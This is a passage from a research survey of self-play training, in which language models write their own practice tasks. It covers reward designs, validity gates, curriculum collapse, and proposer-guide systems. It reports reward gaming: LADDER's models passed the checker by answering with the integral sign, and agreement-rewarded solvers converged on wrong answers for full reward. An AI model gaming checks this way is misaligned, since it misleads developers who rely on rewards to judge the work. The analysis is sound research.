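In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a separate small model rewrites existing tasks that the policy solves more than 80% or less than 20% of the time. Another model judges each step of the policy's attempts, and a summary of the mistakes it finds goes to the rewriting model. When every attempt at one computer task failed, the new version included tips about two specific mistakes. In a text game that the policy always won, the new version required an object that was harder to find.

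The system tests each new version on the policy before accepting it. An easier version must raise the solve rate but keep it below 80%, and a harder one must lower it but keep it above 20%. This is a more direct check than testing only whether a task runs.

Wang and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, so the published scores show how much the rewriting contributed:

| Test | Before training | Full system | Points from rewriting tasks |
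|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, familiar kinds of task | 40.4 | 52.1 | 2.5 |
| Computer use, new kinds of task | 16.1 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Household text game, familiar kinds of task | 39.0 | 60.2 | 4.6 |
| Household text game, new kinds of task | 44.9 | 63.6 | 1.8 |
| Programming (LiveBench) | 31.3 | 43.2 | 3.2 |

Rewriting contributed between a tenth and a little over a quarter of each gain. On the new kinds of task, that is about two extra tasks out of 139 and 134, so those two figures could easily be noise. But the improvement appears in all five rows, so a small real effect is likely.

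The computer tasks come closest to office work, but the way they are graded limited how they could be rewritten. A small program checks whether each task was done, so a task with a different goal needs a different program. Wang and colleagues prepared such variants in advance for 47 of the 230 training tasks. For the rest, the rewriting could only add or remove hints. To check quality, they gave the accepted tasks to a stronger model, which solved at least 94% of them at least once in 16 attempts. This shows that most of the tasks were possible, but not whether anyone would want them done.

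The AI decided how to rewrite the tasks and which steps of an attempt were good. People supplied the original tasks, the thresholds, the acceptance rule and the prepared variants.

### Writing the whole environment

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious of these systems, has one model write complete environments as Python programs, including the starting state, the effect of every action and the reward rules. The same model then learns to act in these environments. It also writes a hint for each one, which may give a strategy but not the answer.

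The hint helps to separate hard environments from impossible ones. The solver plays each environment with and without the hint, and the difference between its average scores is

$$r_D = \bar r_{\text{with hint}} - \bar r_{\text{without hint}}.$$

In one game the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. An environment scores zero on this measure if the solver fails even with the hint, since the task may be impossible. If the solver succeeds without the hint, it has little left to learn. This difference has a weight of only 0.4 in the reward. The other 0.6 depends on whether the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

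Liu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on invented games and tested them on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from an average of 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 when trained on a fixed collection of 400 human-engineered environments. The two smaller models also did better with the invented games than with the fixed collection, but by less than 2 points. About four-fifths of the gain came from four categories of reasoning puzzle, and scores on competition mathematics barely changed.

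Each part of the design seems to contribute. When the proposer didn't receive its usual sampled mathematics and science documents, the average was 53.5, and at one stage it wrote the same maze game 41 times in a row. Without a memory of earlier environments, the average was 53.2. With a fixed set of games written by the stronger GPT-5.5, it was 53.0, so using a stronger model didn't make up for the lack of adaptation. When Liu and colleagues stopped training the proposer and also removed its memory, the average fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model's score. They report each version at the point where it scored best on the test problems, which slightly inflates all of these figures.

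Even at the end of the run, the solver's win rate was between 20% and 80% in only about a third of the environments. The proposer did learn to make its games harder in at least one visible way. The share of its physics games that stated the governing formula at the start fell from 25% early on to 5% later. A solver can often recall or derive a missing physics formula, but the same reward could also favour an office task that states an arbitrary convention, such as which address determines a customer's region, only in the hint.

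In a second set of runs, the model wrote simulated software tools and requests a user might make. The largest model's scores on three tests of tool use rose by 3.6, 5.7 and 13.9 points. The biggest gain was on the test whose tasks most resembled the generated environments, and people had written the prompt with that general type of task in mind. Liu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on fixed tool environments, so the gains don't show how much the adaptation added.

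The AI decided the content, rules and rewards of every environment and wrote the hints. People chose the six skills the games had to exercise, the source documents, the target range of win rates, the validity checks and the learning algorithm.

### Whether learnable tasks are useful

People controlled the kinds of task in all of these systems, and this affected the results. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model in Self-play SWE-RL to introduce bugs, it tended to change a single line, for example by changing a variable's value from 0 to 1, and the solver learned the least from these bugs. They therefore instructed the model to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable, or to undo past improvements recorded in the project's history. A mixture of the two worked best. In SPADE, reducing the list of skills from six to two lowered the average from 58.3 to 53.7,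 a drop equal to more than half of the gain.

The proposers' rewards can't replace these choices, because they mostly measure whether a task is learnable, meaning that the current policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A learnable task is useful only if somebody needs the result, or if practising it improves work that somebody needs. Suppose a proposer asks for revenue by the number of vowels in each region's name, and the solver gets this right half the time. R-Zero's formula would give the question the highest possible reward, even though a sales director would have no use for the table.

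Practice on it might still help with real reports. SPADE's games have no value in themselves, yet training on them improved scores in science and programming. Testing this would mean training on a set of tasks and then measuring performance on outside work, as Park and colleagues proposed for environments in general. None of these systems rewards its proposer according to such a measurement, and the computation required is an obvious obstacle. A single run of Self-play SWE-RL used 512 high-end graphics processors, so nobody is likely to repeat it 80 times to compare proposers, as researchers did to compare reward functions for simulated robots. The systems use solve rates because those are available within minutes.

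Self-play SWE-RL partly avoids the problem by starting from software that people had a reason to write and testing on problems from real projects. An office equivalent would start from a firm's own workbooks and past requests. Even then, a reward for learnability would undervalue some of the most valuable practice. If a policy already gets 95% of invoices right, about two-thirds of its groups of eight attempts are all correct and contribute nothing to training. Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer an average reward of only 0.05 for such a task, and the formula in Self-play SWE-RL would give −0.71. But reducing the number of wrong invoices from 50 in a thousand to one may be what allows the firm to use the policy without a person checking every invoice.

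## Experiments on why self-set training stalls or collapses

Many systems that set their own tasks improve for a few rounds and then stall or get worse, as R-Zero did after round 4 of 15. Researchers have mostly responded by changing the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gate matters more than the rewards.

### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

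They used a loop similar to Absolute Zero's. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes short Python functions, each with an input, and then predicts what each function prints. They varied three parts of the loop:

- The solver earned its reward either by predicting the real output or by agreeing with its other attempts. Under the agreement rule, an answer that $k$ of 16 attempts share earns $k/16$, whether it is right or wrong.
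- The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often. The standard for failure was either the program's real output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
- With the gate on, a program entered training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, anything in a readable format entered.

That makes eight combinations, of which they ran seven. They repeated the runs in an artificial language with 15 operations on two whole numbers. The model had not seen this language in pretraining, and every valid expression in it has exactly one answer. The table gives accuracy on separate test problems:

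| Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Real output | Real output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Real output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
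| Own claim | Agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate learned and every run without it collapsed. In the artificial language, only the solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed. The test in that language had 150 problems, giving a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the collapse is clearer than the gains of 7 to 10 points with the gate on.

The difference between the two languages suggests two separate causes. Without the gate, the Python proposer began writing programs whose output depends on chance details, such as the order in which Python prints a set. Even a solver with access to the real output can't learn to predict these. The artificial language has no such programs, so its interpreter already rules out some of what the gate would reject.

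Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward became uninformative. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it less easily explains why its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. The drop may have occurred because the same model is both proposer and solver. Under the published formula, the proposer gets the full reward for a program when every attempt by the solver fails, so training the model to write more such programs may also have made its answers worse.

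In these runs, the AI wrote the programs, and under the agreement rule its own answers determined the reward. People chose the kind of task, the languages, the reward formulas, the gate and the tests.

### How a wrong answer earns full reward

The second cause follows from the arithmetic of GRPO. Suppose a function prints 14. Of 16 attempts, nine predict 12, five predict 14 and the last two each give a different answer. Each attempt's reward is the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so the rewards are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.06. The GRPO scores are then +0.80 for 12, −0.62 for the right answer and −2.04 for each of the other two, so the update makes the right answer less probable. Once all 16 attempts predict 12, each earns the full reward of 1. Their GRPO scores are then all zero, and training does not move the policy away from the wrong answer.

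Pu and colleagues tracked this by measuring the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy. In the two Python runs with agreement rewards and no gate, the difference rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver agreed with itself almost completely and was almost always wrong. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

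With the gate on, the difference stayed near zero. This is probably because correct attempts agree when a program has one fixed output, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Ambiguous programs have no single correct output, but a solver can still earn full reward on them by always giving the same answer.

In Python, the agreement solver collapsed in fewer steps when its proposer measured failure against the real output than when the proposer used its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer writing cleaner programs when it used the real output, which made it easier for the solver to reach agreement.

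This explanation is incomplete, because the gate also supplies clean programs, and training with the same pair of rewards worked well when the gate was in place. A simpler factor may also contribute. Rewarding the proposer more when the solver is truly wrong encourages it to find tasks on which the solver's common answer is a mistake, and the agreement rule then reinforces that mistake. But this doesn't explain why the gate prevented the problem either. The effect also didn't fully carry over to the artificial language, where the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

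### A leaking gate

Real gates let some bad tasks through, so Pu and colleagues also tried a gate that admitted each failed program with a fixed probability. The solver earned its reward through agreement, and the proposer used its own claims. Accuracy on Python output prediction was 0.674 when the gate admitted no failed programs, 0.668 when the probability was 5%, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%.

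The problem was visible much earlier in the training data, where the difference between agreement and accuracy had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44 at a 5% leak. A broad average over several tests showed the problem late. At a 40% leak, it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the model had lost the skill it was practising.

The share of bad tasks in training depends on both the gate's leak rate and the share of bad tasks the proposer writes. If half of the proposer's programs are bad, a 5% leak rate makes about 5% of the admitted tasks bad. If 90% are bad, the same leak rate makes 31% of the admitted tasks bad. So the same gate can become less adequate if the proposer starts writing a larger share of bad tasks.

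The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450, accuracy had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. A 5% leak from the start had barely lowered accuracy, so either late leaks do more harm or results vary a good deal between runs. Pu and colleagues publish only one result per setting, so either explanation is possible.

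In the leak experiments, the AI again wrote the programs and supplied the answers it was rewarded for matching, while people set the rate and timing of the leak.

### New wording, old questions

Under the strict gate, learning was fast for about 160 steps, slowed while the solver practised on stored tasks, and stopped after about 440 steps. Late in that run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were both valid and at a useful difficulty. Loosening the gate didn't help, because the proposer was running out of suitable new problems.

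*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined this shortage in R-Zero. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions to be equivalent to an earlier one at first, and 84% later. R-Zero's penalty for repetition nevertheless fell during training. The penalty only compares wording within a batch, so it can miss questions that use different words but need the same equations, such as a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of vehicles.

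Their remedy is to translate each question into a short program that solves it, with neutral names in place of chickens or cars, and to compare the programs. The proposer loses reward if a new program resembles one from any earlier round:

$$P = \tfrac12\,[s_{\max}-0.5]_+ + \tfrac12\,[s_{\text{mean}}-0.25]_+$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the closest earlier question, $s_{\text{mean}}$ is the average similarity to all earlier questions, and any bracketed term that is negative is set to zero. If $s_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $s_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, which is half of the largest reward a question can earn for its difficulty.

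Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 52.6, while R-Zero reached 49.1 in round 3 and then fell back to 42.9. With 8 billion parameters, R-Diverse ended at 56.5, while R-Zero peaked at 54.7 and ended at 53.1. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1. GPT-4o still judged 53% of R-Diverse's new questions equivalent to old ones.

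Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, used a map of topics instead. A program sorted about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning, and a running count recorded how often the proposer visited each group. The proposer's reward is

$$r = g(p)\left(1 + 5\,e^{-n/\bar n}\right),$$

where $g(p)$ is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, $n$ is the count for the question's group and $\bar n$ the average count. A question from an unvisited group earns six times its difficulty reward, compared with about 2.8 times for a group with an average count. A question outside the permitted range of difficulty earns nothing, however rare its topic.

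Mishra reports the best result on six of seven tests, with gains over R-Zero of 4.0 points on AMC and 3.7 on Minerva. The system also restarts the proposer from the latest solver in every round, so the topic map may not account for the whole gain. The map also limits what counts as variety, because it places every question in one of 128 groups drawn from problems people had already collected.

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) barred the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of its word fragments while it wrote each batch of questions. The proposer could work around any one set of missing fragments, but it couldn't settle on a fixed template because the set changed with every batch, so the restriction broadened its search.

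Scores are averages of three runs per setting. After five rounds, removing 25% of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's score on six mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8. The untrained model scored 38.9, so R-Zero alone had added only 0.5 points by then. With 4 billion parameters, removing 15% raised the score from 38.3 to 39.3, but removing 25% lowered it to 36.5. The right amount apparently depends on the model's size and has to be found by testing.

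Dineen and colleagues also found that more variety didn't stop the proposer's answers from becoming less accurate. The share that were correct fell from 56–81% in the first round to about 32–39% in the last, with or without the missing vocabulary. They therefore had GPT-5-mini solve the final questions independently and kept only those where its answer matched the proposer's, between 20% and 31% of each set. A fresh model scored 41.3 after training on the more varied filtered set and 38.2 after training on the ordinary one, compared with 30.1 untrained. Variety still helped after filtering, which suggests that a training loop needs both varied questions and correct answers.

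In all three projects, the AI wrote the questions and supplied the answers it trained on. People chose the subject, the permitted difficulty, the measure of similarity, the topic map or the share of missing vocabulary, and the tests.

### When new questions have nothing left to teach

Wang and colleagues, who ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, wanted a warning before accuracy drops. They train a very small language model on the questions and answers of the previous round and test how well it predicts the new ones. If $\bar\ell$ is its average prediction error per word fragment and $D_t$ the material from round $t$, the *learnable information gain* is

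$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

A value near zero means the new round is about as predictable as the old one. In the R-Zero run, the value was near zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across all six methods tested, this warning sign appeared one to four rounds before the peak. Ordinary measures, such as variety of wording, gave no clear warning.

Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. This rule raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 50.2 to 52.5, and giving more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers raised it to 53.6. Stopping matters because continued training removes solutions the model already had. Between R-Zero's peak and its last round, the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%.

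The AI wrote the questions and answers, and the small model's predictions determined their weights. People designed the measure and set the threshold for stopping.

These results narrow the claim that a strict gate is sufficient. The six methods included Absolute Zero, which checks its tasks by running them, and its performance also rose, levelled off and declined. R-Diverse followed the same pattern, although it had improved throughout Li and colleagues' five rounds. A gate that keeps out false tasks can't make the proposer produce new tasks.

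The results don't weaken the case for a gate, however, because the gain measures unfamiliarity, and nonsense is also unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues also kept the majority vote as the answer key, so they didn't test whether novelty can replace correctness.

R-Zero is a partial exception to the result without a gate, since it improves for a few rounds without checking any answer against ground truth. It discards questions on which the solver's answers agree too much or too little, which may delay the complete agreement seen in Pu and colleagues' runs.

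### Training without a grader for the target

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer a stronger exception, because its subtitle describes scaling "without a verifier". The model must solve a single hard programming problem with no way to check its answer. A proposer, Qwen3-8B with a small set of extra trainable weights, reads the problem and invents related exercises. For each exercise, it first writes a solution program, then derives the problem statement and test inputs from it. Running the program gives the correct outputs. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, with its own extra weights, practises on the exercises and then attempts the original problem.

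The test used programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6 that the untrained model solved in some attempts, but fewer than 70%. With no grader for the original problem, training raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points, mostly within ten steps. Results barely improved on problems the model had solved in at most 10% of attempts.

The experiment lacks a grader only for the original problem. The exercises still go through a filter, which removes programs that crash, run too long or always print the same output, and the solver earns its reward by passing tests. The experiment therefore supports the narrower but useful conclusion that a model can prepare for a task nobody can grade if it can practise on related tasks that a computer can grade. The AI chose the exercises, their solutions and the test inputs, while people chose the target problems, the filter, the reward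 formulas and the preferred difficulty.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026; not the Yu of R-Few) studies tasks whose answers no program can test. Nine language models judged 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without a rubric (an explicit list of criteria), the models chose the correct answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, which is about chance or worse. With a rubric, they averaged between 64% and 84%. The models chose the preferred answers, while people annotated the examples and decided which biases to test.

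They also asked models to invent 1,000 requests and measured how many distinct kinds there were. Without examples, GPT-5.5 produced the equivalent of 11 kinds and DeepSeek-V4 of 12. The best method, which drew on a whole set of 175 sample requests, produced 29. People chose the samples and decided how the AI would use them. This is mainly a position paper, but its comparison supports starting from outside examples. Pu and colleagues also recommend this once a proposer runs out of new tasks.

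Yu, Mou and colleagues also found that progress stalled in two small mathematics models trained partly on their own answers. By the third round, average scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the larger, but further rounds added little or lowered the scores. People chose the training method and the tests.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The collapse experiments used models with 4 billion parameters and functions that had to finish within ten seconds. Their result about agreement should partly apply to larger models, because complete agreement on a wrong answer earns full reward at any model size. How often this happens surely depends on the model. A stronger solver's most common answer is right more often, and in Li and colleagues' tests R-Zero lost 6.2 points after its peak with the smaller model and 1.6 with the larger. But a stronger proposer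 may be better at finding tasks that exploit a weak check.

GPT-5.5's repetitive requests give reason to expect problems with variety in frontier systems too. Self-play SWE-RL and SPADE trained models with around 30 billion parameters and kept validity checks on, so their results are compatible with the gate result but don't test it. Together, this evidence suggests that frontier systems will have the same kinds of failure, but it doesn't establish that a 20% leak would be safe for them or that their decline would come after four rounds.

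Longer tasks also change what a gate has to check. When the task is to predict a function's output, running the function twice takes seconds, and the output is correct by definition. For the revenue report, recalculating the workbook twice would catch a formula that uses random numbers, but not one that adds returned goods instead of subtracting them, because that formula gives the same wrong total each time. The check would also reject a legitimate report that uses live exchange rates, unless someone fixed the rates first.

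For work that no program can fully check, a gate could test whether the request is clear enough to have a right answer. Two analysts, or two unrelated models, would receive the same records and instruction, and the task would enter training only if they reached the same figures. This would filter out a request that doesn't say how to treat returns. A written recommendation has several good answers, so the gate would instead test whether independent reviewers prefer the same draft. Agreement is more useful here than in the solver's reward because training doesn't push the reviewers towards it, though models with similar pretraining may share a mistake.

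A single model with a rubric is cheaper, but a best average of 84% leaves many errors, and the proposer can learn which weak tasks the model accepts. People would therefore need to inspect a random sample of the admitted tasks. If 59 sampled tasks are all sound, the share of bad tasks is below 5% with 95% confidence. Inspecting them would take perhaps a few days of expert work and would have to be repeated as the proposer changes.

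## Experiments in which a model breaks a hard goal into steps

Most of the proposers described so far earned reward for proposing tasks of suitable difficulty and had no particular goal to work towards. A model can also start from a problem that the solver always fails, such as the one about sales records with return codes, and break it into steps itself by writing easier problems that lead up to it.

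### Easier integrals

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a model write easier versions of each integral, then easier versions of those, up to three levels deep. The solver practised on all of them, and a program checked its answers by numerical integration over five short, randomly placed intervals.

One experiment used 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve and the small model Llama 3.2 3B could not, with ten for training and 100 for testing. Llama trained on about 500 versions of each training integral, 5,000 problems in total, and its test accuracy rose from 1% to 82%. When it trained only on the ten original integrals, its accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to zero within 30 training steps.

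This large effect is consistent with how GRPO works, since it gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. It is weaker evidence that a model has to write the easier problems itself, because Simonds and Yoshiyama didn't train a comparison model on thousands of ordinary textbook integrals.

The model was also unreliable at judging what is easier. One published example starts from

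$$\int \frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx.$$

The denominator is $(x^2+1)^2$, so the fraction reduces to $1/(x^2+1)$, a standard integral. The first "simpler" version, $\int x^2/(x^4+1)\,dx$, is much harder. In the Llama experiment, about 8% of the versions were too hard for a symbolic mathematics program to solve within five seconds. Such mistakes wasted computation but did little other harm, because a problem that the solver never gets right earns no reward. A bad practice problem is therefore much less harmful than a false checkpoint that the learner has to pass.

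When Simonds and Yoshiyama simply asked the model for easier versions of an integral, the results were repetitive. So they had the model list ways to change an integral, put three to five of these changes into each prompt, and told it to think like Euler or Gauss. They also had to fix the answer checker, because models had learned to pass by answering with the integral sign itself.

A model with 7 billion parameters then practised on 9,000 versions of old questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Its score on the 20 questions of the 2025 qualifying exam rose from 50% to 73%. It then practised on about 800 versions of each question it still got wrong, which brought the score to 90%. OpenAI's o1 scored 80%, but the comparison is loose. The smaller model got credit for a question if any attempt during this extra practice passed the checker, while o1 had no checker, as Simonds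 and Yoshiyama acknowledge.

In LADDER, the AI wrote the practice integrals and the list of changes. People chose the original integrals, the prompts, the mix of easier and equally hard versions, and the checker.

### Practice for a single theorem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the same idea to theorems on a much larger scale. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes what it does when searching fails to produce a proof. The language model Gemini writes variants of the theorem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, guided by prompts with examples drawn from 791 pairs of problems and variants. Promising variants go back to Gemini as starting points for up to 15 rounds, which yields hundreds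 of thousands of variants for each target. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on these and on the target.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. A TPU is Google's processor for AI.

| Average computation per problem | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
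| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row used 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so part of the gain may come from computation alone. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours multiplied the computation by 360 and added 10.5 and 11.5 points. At the same rate of improvement per tenfold increase, 1,000 times more search would add about 12 and 13.5 points, while practice on variants added 14.6 and 16.7. The advantage of practice is probably larger than this comparison suggests, since more search tends to bring diminishing returns, but the published results don't include a search that used as much computation.

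At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the year's hardest, after two to three days of practice on each. The AI wrote most of the variants and found the proofs. People translated the competition problems into Lean, chose the example pairs and the strategies they illustrate, wrote the programs that produced the remaining variants, and set the training procedure.

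### A Guide for the proposer

Gemini did not learn from AlphaProof's progress. A proposer that does learn can adapt to the solver, but it can also drift towards tasks that earn reward without helping the solver. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in unusually long runs. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. One copy is the solver, another is the proposer, and the third is the Guide, which scores the proposer's theorems and stays fixed during self-play.

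The targets are 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads it and writes one related theorem that should be easier.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every invented theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
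4. The proposer trains on the rewards for its theorems.

Unlike the conjecturer that Chen and Li analysed, which moves between neighbouring theorems, this proposer always has a particular unsolved problem in front of it. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

The first factor is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solve rate. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of that round. The Guide calculates the second factor from three judgments:

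$$R_{\text{guide}} = r + (2-c) + (1-d).$$

Here $r$ is the theorem's relevance to the target, from 0 to 5, and $c$ is the complexity of its conclusion, from 0 to 4. The last term, $d$, is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If $c$ is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

Suppose the target is a statement about the sides of a triangle, and the proposer writes a version that assumes the sides are in order of length. The solver proves it in two of eight attempts, so the difficulty factor is 0.75. The Guide gives it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity and finds no unnecessary assumptions, for a score of 6. The reward is then $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$, out of a possible 7. A second theorem claims that at least one of several unrelated statements is true, and the solver proves it once in eight attempts. Its difficulty factor is higher, at 0.875, but its complexity of 3 makes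 the reward zero. (The system later rescales all rewards in a round to between 0 and 1.)

The formula gives neatness a lot of weight. A clean theorem unrelated to the target can score $1+2+1=4$, the same as a directly useful theorem with a moderately complex conclusion and an unnecessary assumption.

### What 200 rounds achieved

Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved once the solver had proved it at any point in training, and fitted a curve to this count to estimate where it would level off. The estimate for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, which they report as 7% above the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that trained on the targets alone. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that method's estimated long-run level in fewer than 80 rounds.

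The best of the three methods left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million generated attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of these, though it took 8 million attempts. A second run of the best method would probably have solved a few too, since these targets were selected because one run missed them. But self-play made steady progress on them from the start, which is hard to attribute to luck.

After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a related model almost 100 times its size, did with four attempts per problem. This shows that a small model can make progress on a fixed list of hard problems with enough practice. Because the small model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, the comparison doesn't establish which model is better at mathematics in general.

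### Which parts mattered

Bailey and colleagues then tested the system without the Guide and without showing the proposer the unsolved targets. The proposer still wrote many theorems that were difficult but provable, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. This suggests that practice at a suitable difficulty is not enough by itself.

The estimated long-run solve rate was 65.5% when the proposer saw the targets but had no Guide, compared with 67.1% for the full system. Most of the gain over the baseline therefore came from showing the proposer what the solver couldn't do. The 1.6-point difference is small. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data varied the estimate by 1.1 points, and that variation doesn't include differences between repeated training runs. But the full system was ahead throughout training, so the Guide probably helped a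 little.

The Guide's effect on the invented theorems was much clearer. Without the Guide, the share of invented theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose from a low level to over 80%, while fewer than 10% of the targets had one. Conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove more of these theorems and so had more training material, but it solved fewer targets. With the Guide, the theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets. The degeneration began only after about 4 million attempts, so shorter experiments might have missed it, and the Guide might matter more in longer ones.

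A proposer that was given the targets but didn't learn did better than the baseline and worse than the version without a Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem this proposer could write, so fewer of its theorems remained useful for training. AlphaProof's proposer was also fixed, but it wrote far more variants for each target.

The solver's training method mattered too. With CISPO, which compares groups of attempts as GRPO does, the solver's answers became nearly identical across attempts. Most solve rates were then zero or one, so the proposer earned almost no reward, and adding self-play to CISPO brought no benefit.

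The experiment only partly supports the central hypothesis that a language model can tell whether a smaller problem is useful for reaching a goal. Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions by reading invented theorems from a long trial run, looking for flaws, and telling the Guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. The final instructions explicitly penalise alternatives joined by "or". A short program could count those, and it might have prevented much of the degeneration without judging whether a problem was useful.

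In Self-Guided Self-Play, the AI chose which easier theorems to write and rated each one by the Guide's criteria. People chose the targets, the proof checker, the reward formula, the Guide's criteria and the training method. Other models filtered out targets that were easy or appeared false.

### Rewarding the proposer for the solver's progress

A Guide predicts whether a practice problem will help, but one can also train a solver on the problem and measure the result. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) used that result to reward a proposer. They worked with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, selected mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, and set half of them aside for testing.

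One copy of the model, the teacher, writes sets of 64 questions with answers. A second copy, the student, trains on one set for ten short steps and then attempts 64 of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for that set is

$$R = \text{accuracy after practice} - \text{accuracy before practice}.$$

The student then returns to its earlier state before the next set is tried. When the teacher's average reward exceeds one percentage point, the improved student becomes the new starting point. The teacher is never given the hard problems, and its only feedback is whether its questions helped.

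The signal is coarse, since one more correct answer out of 64 raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Sundaram and colleagues therefore trained several students on each set and averaged their results, which took a lot of compute.

On the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, direct training produced a model that solved 9.6% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts. Practice on the teacher's questions raised this by 9.3 points. Direct training with four times as many rollouts per problem raised it by only 2.8 points, so extra computation of that kind doesn't explain the gain from the teacher's questions. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.5% to about 2%, so the model was still unreliable.

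They also trained three teachers to write questions of moderate difficulty. Those teachers wrote much less varied questions, and one teacher's questions hardly helped. This agrees with the finding that Bailey and colleagues' proposer was useless without targets.

According to Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 63% of the teacher's questions made mathematical sense, and only about a third came with a fully correct answer. Pu and colleagues saw a collapse when bad tasks entered training, but their solver trained for hundreds of steps on rewards for agreeing with itself. Sundaram and colleagues' student practised briefly and also trained on real problems with correct answers, and its teacher was rewarded only when the questions helped. Wrong answers may be tolerable when something outside the training loop measures the outcome.

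A teacher model adds little when suitable easy problems already exist. Training on the teacher's questions produced 75% of the gain from training on the 6,750 ordinary problems in MATH. A random selection of 128 of those problems worked about as well as the full set.

The AI decided which questions to write and supplied their answers. People chose the hard problems and their correct answers, the measure of progress, the length of practice and the threshold for moving on.

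### Dividing the work among subagents

A model can prepare for a hard task by solving easier problems first, and it can also divide the task while working on it. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one model, the orchestrator, creates helpers called subagents as it needs them. The orchestrator gives each subagent a role, tools and part of the task, then combines their results. For the revenue report, one subagent might match returns to sales while another looks up exchange rates.

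Developers have begun to train orchestrators with reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system it covers whose developer openly reports such training. Moonshot reports that K2.5 coordinates up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and that the later K2.6 coordinates up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

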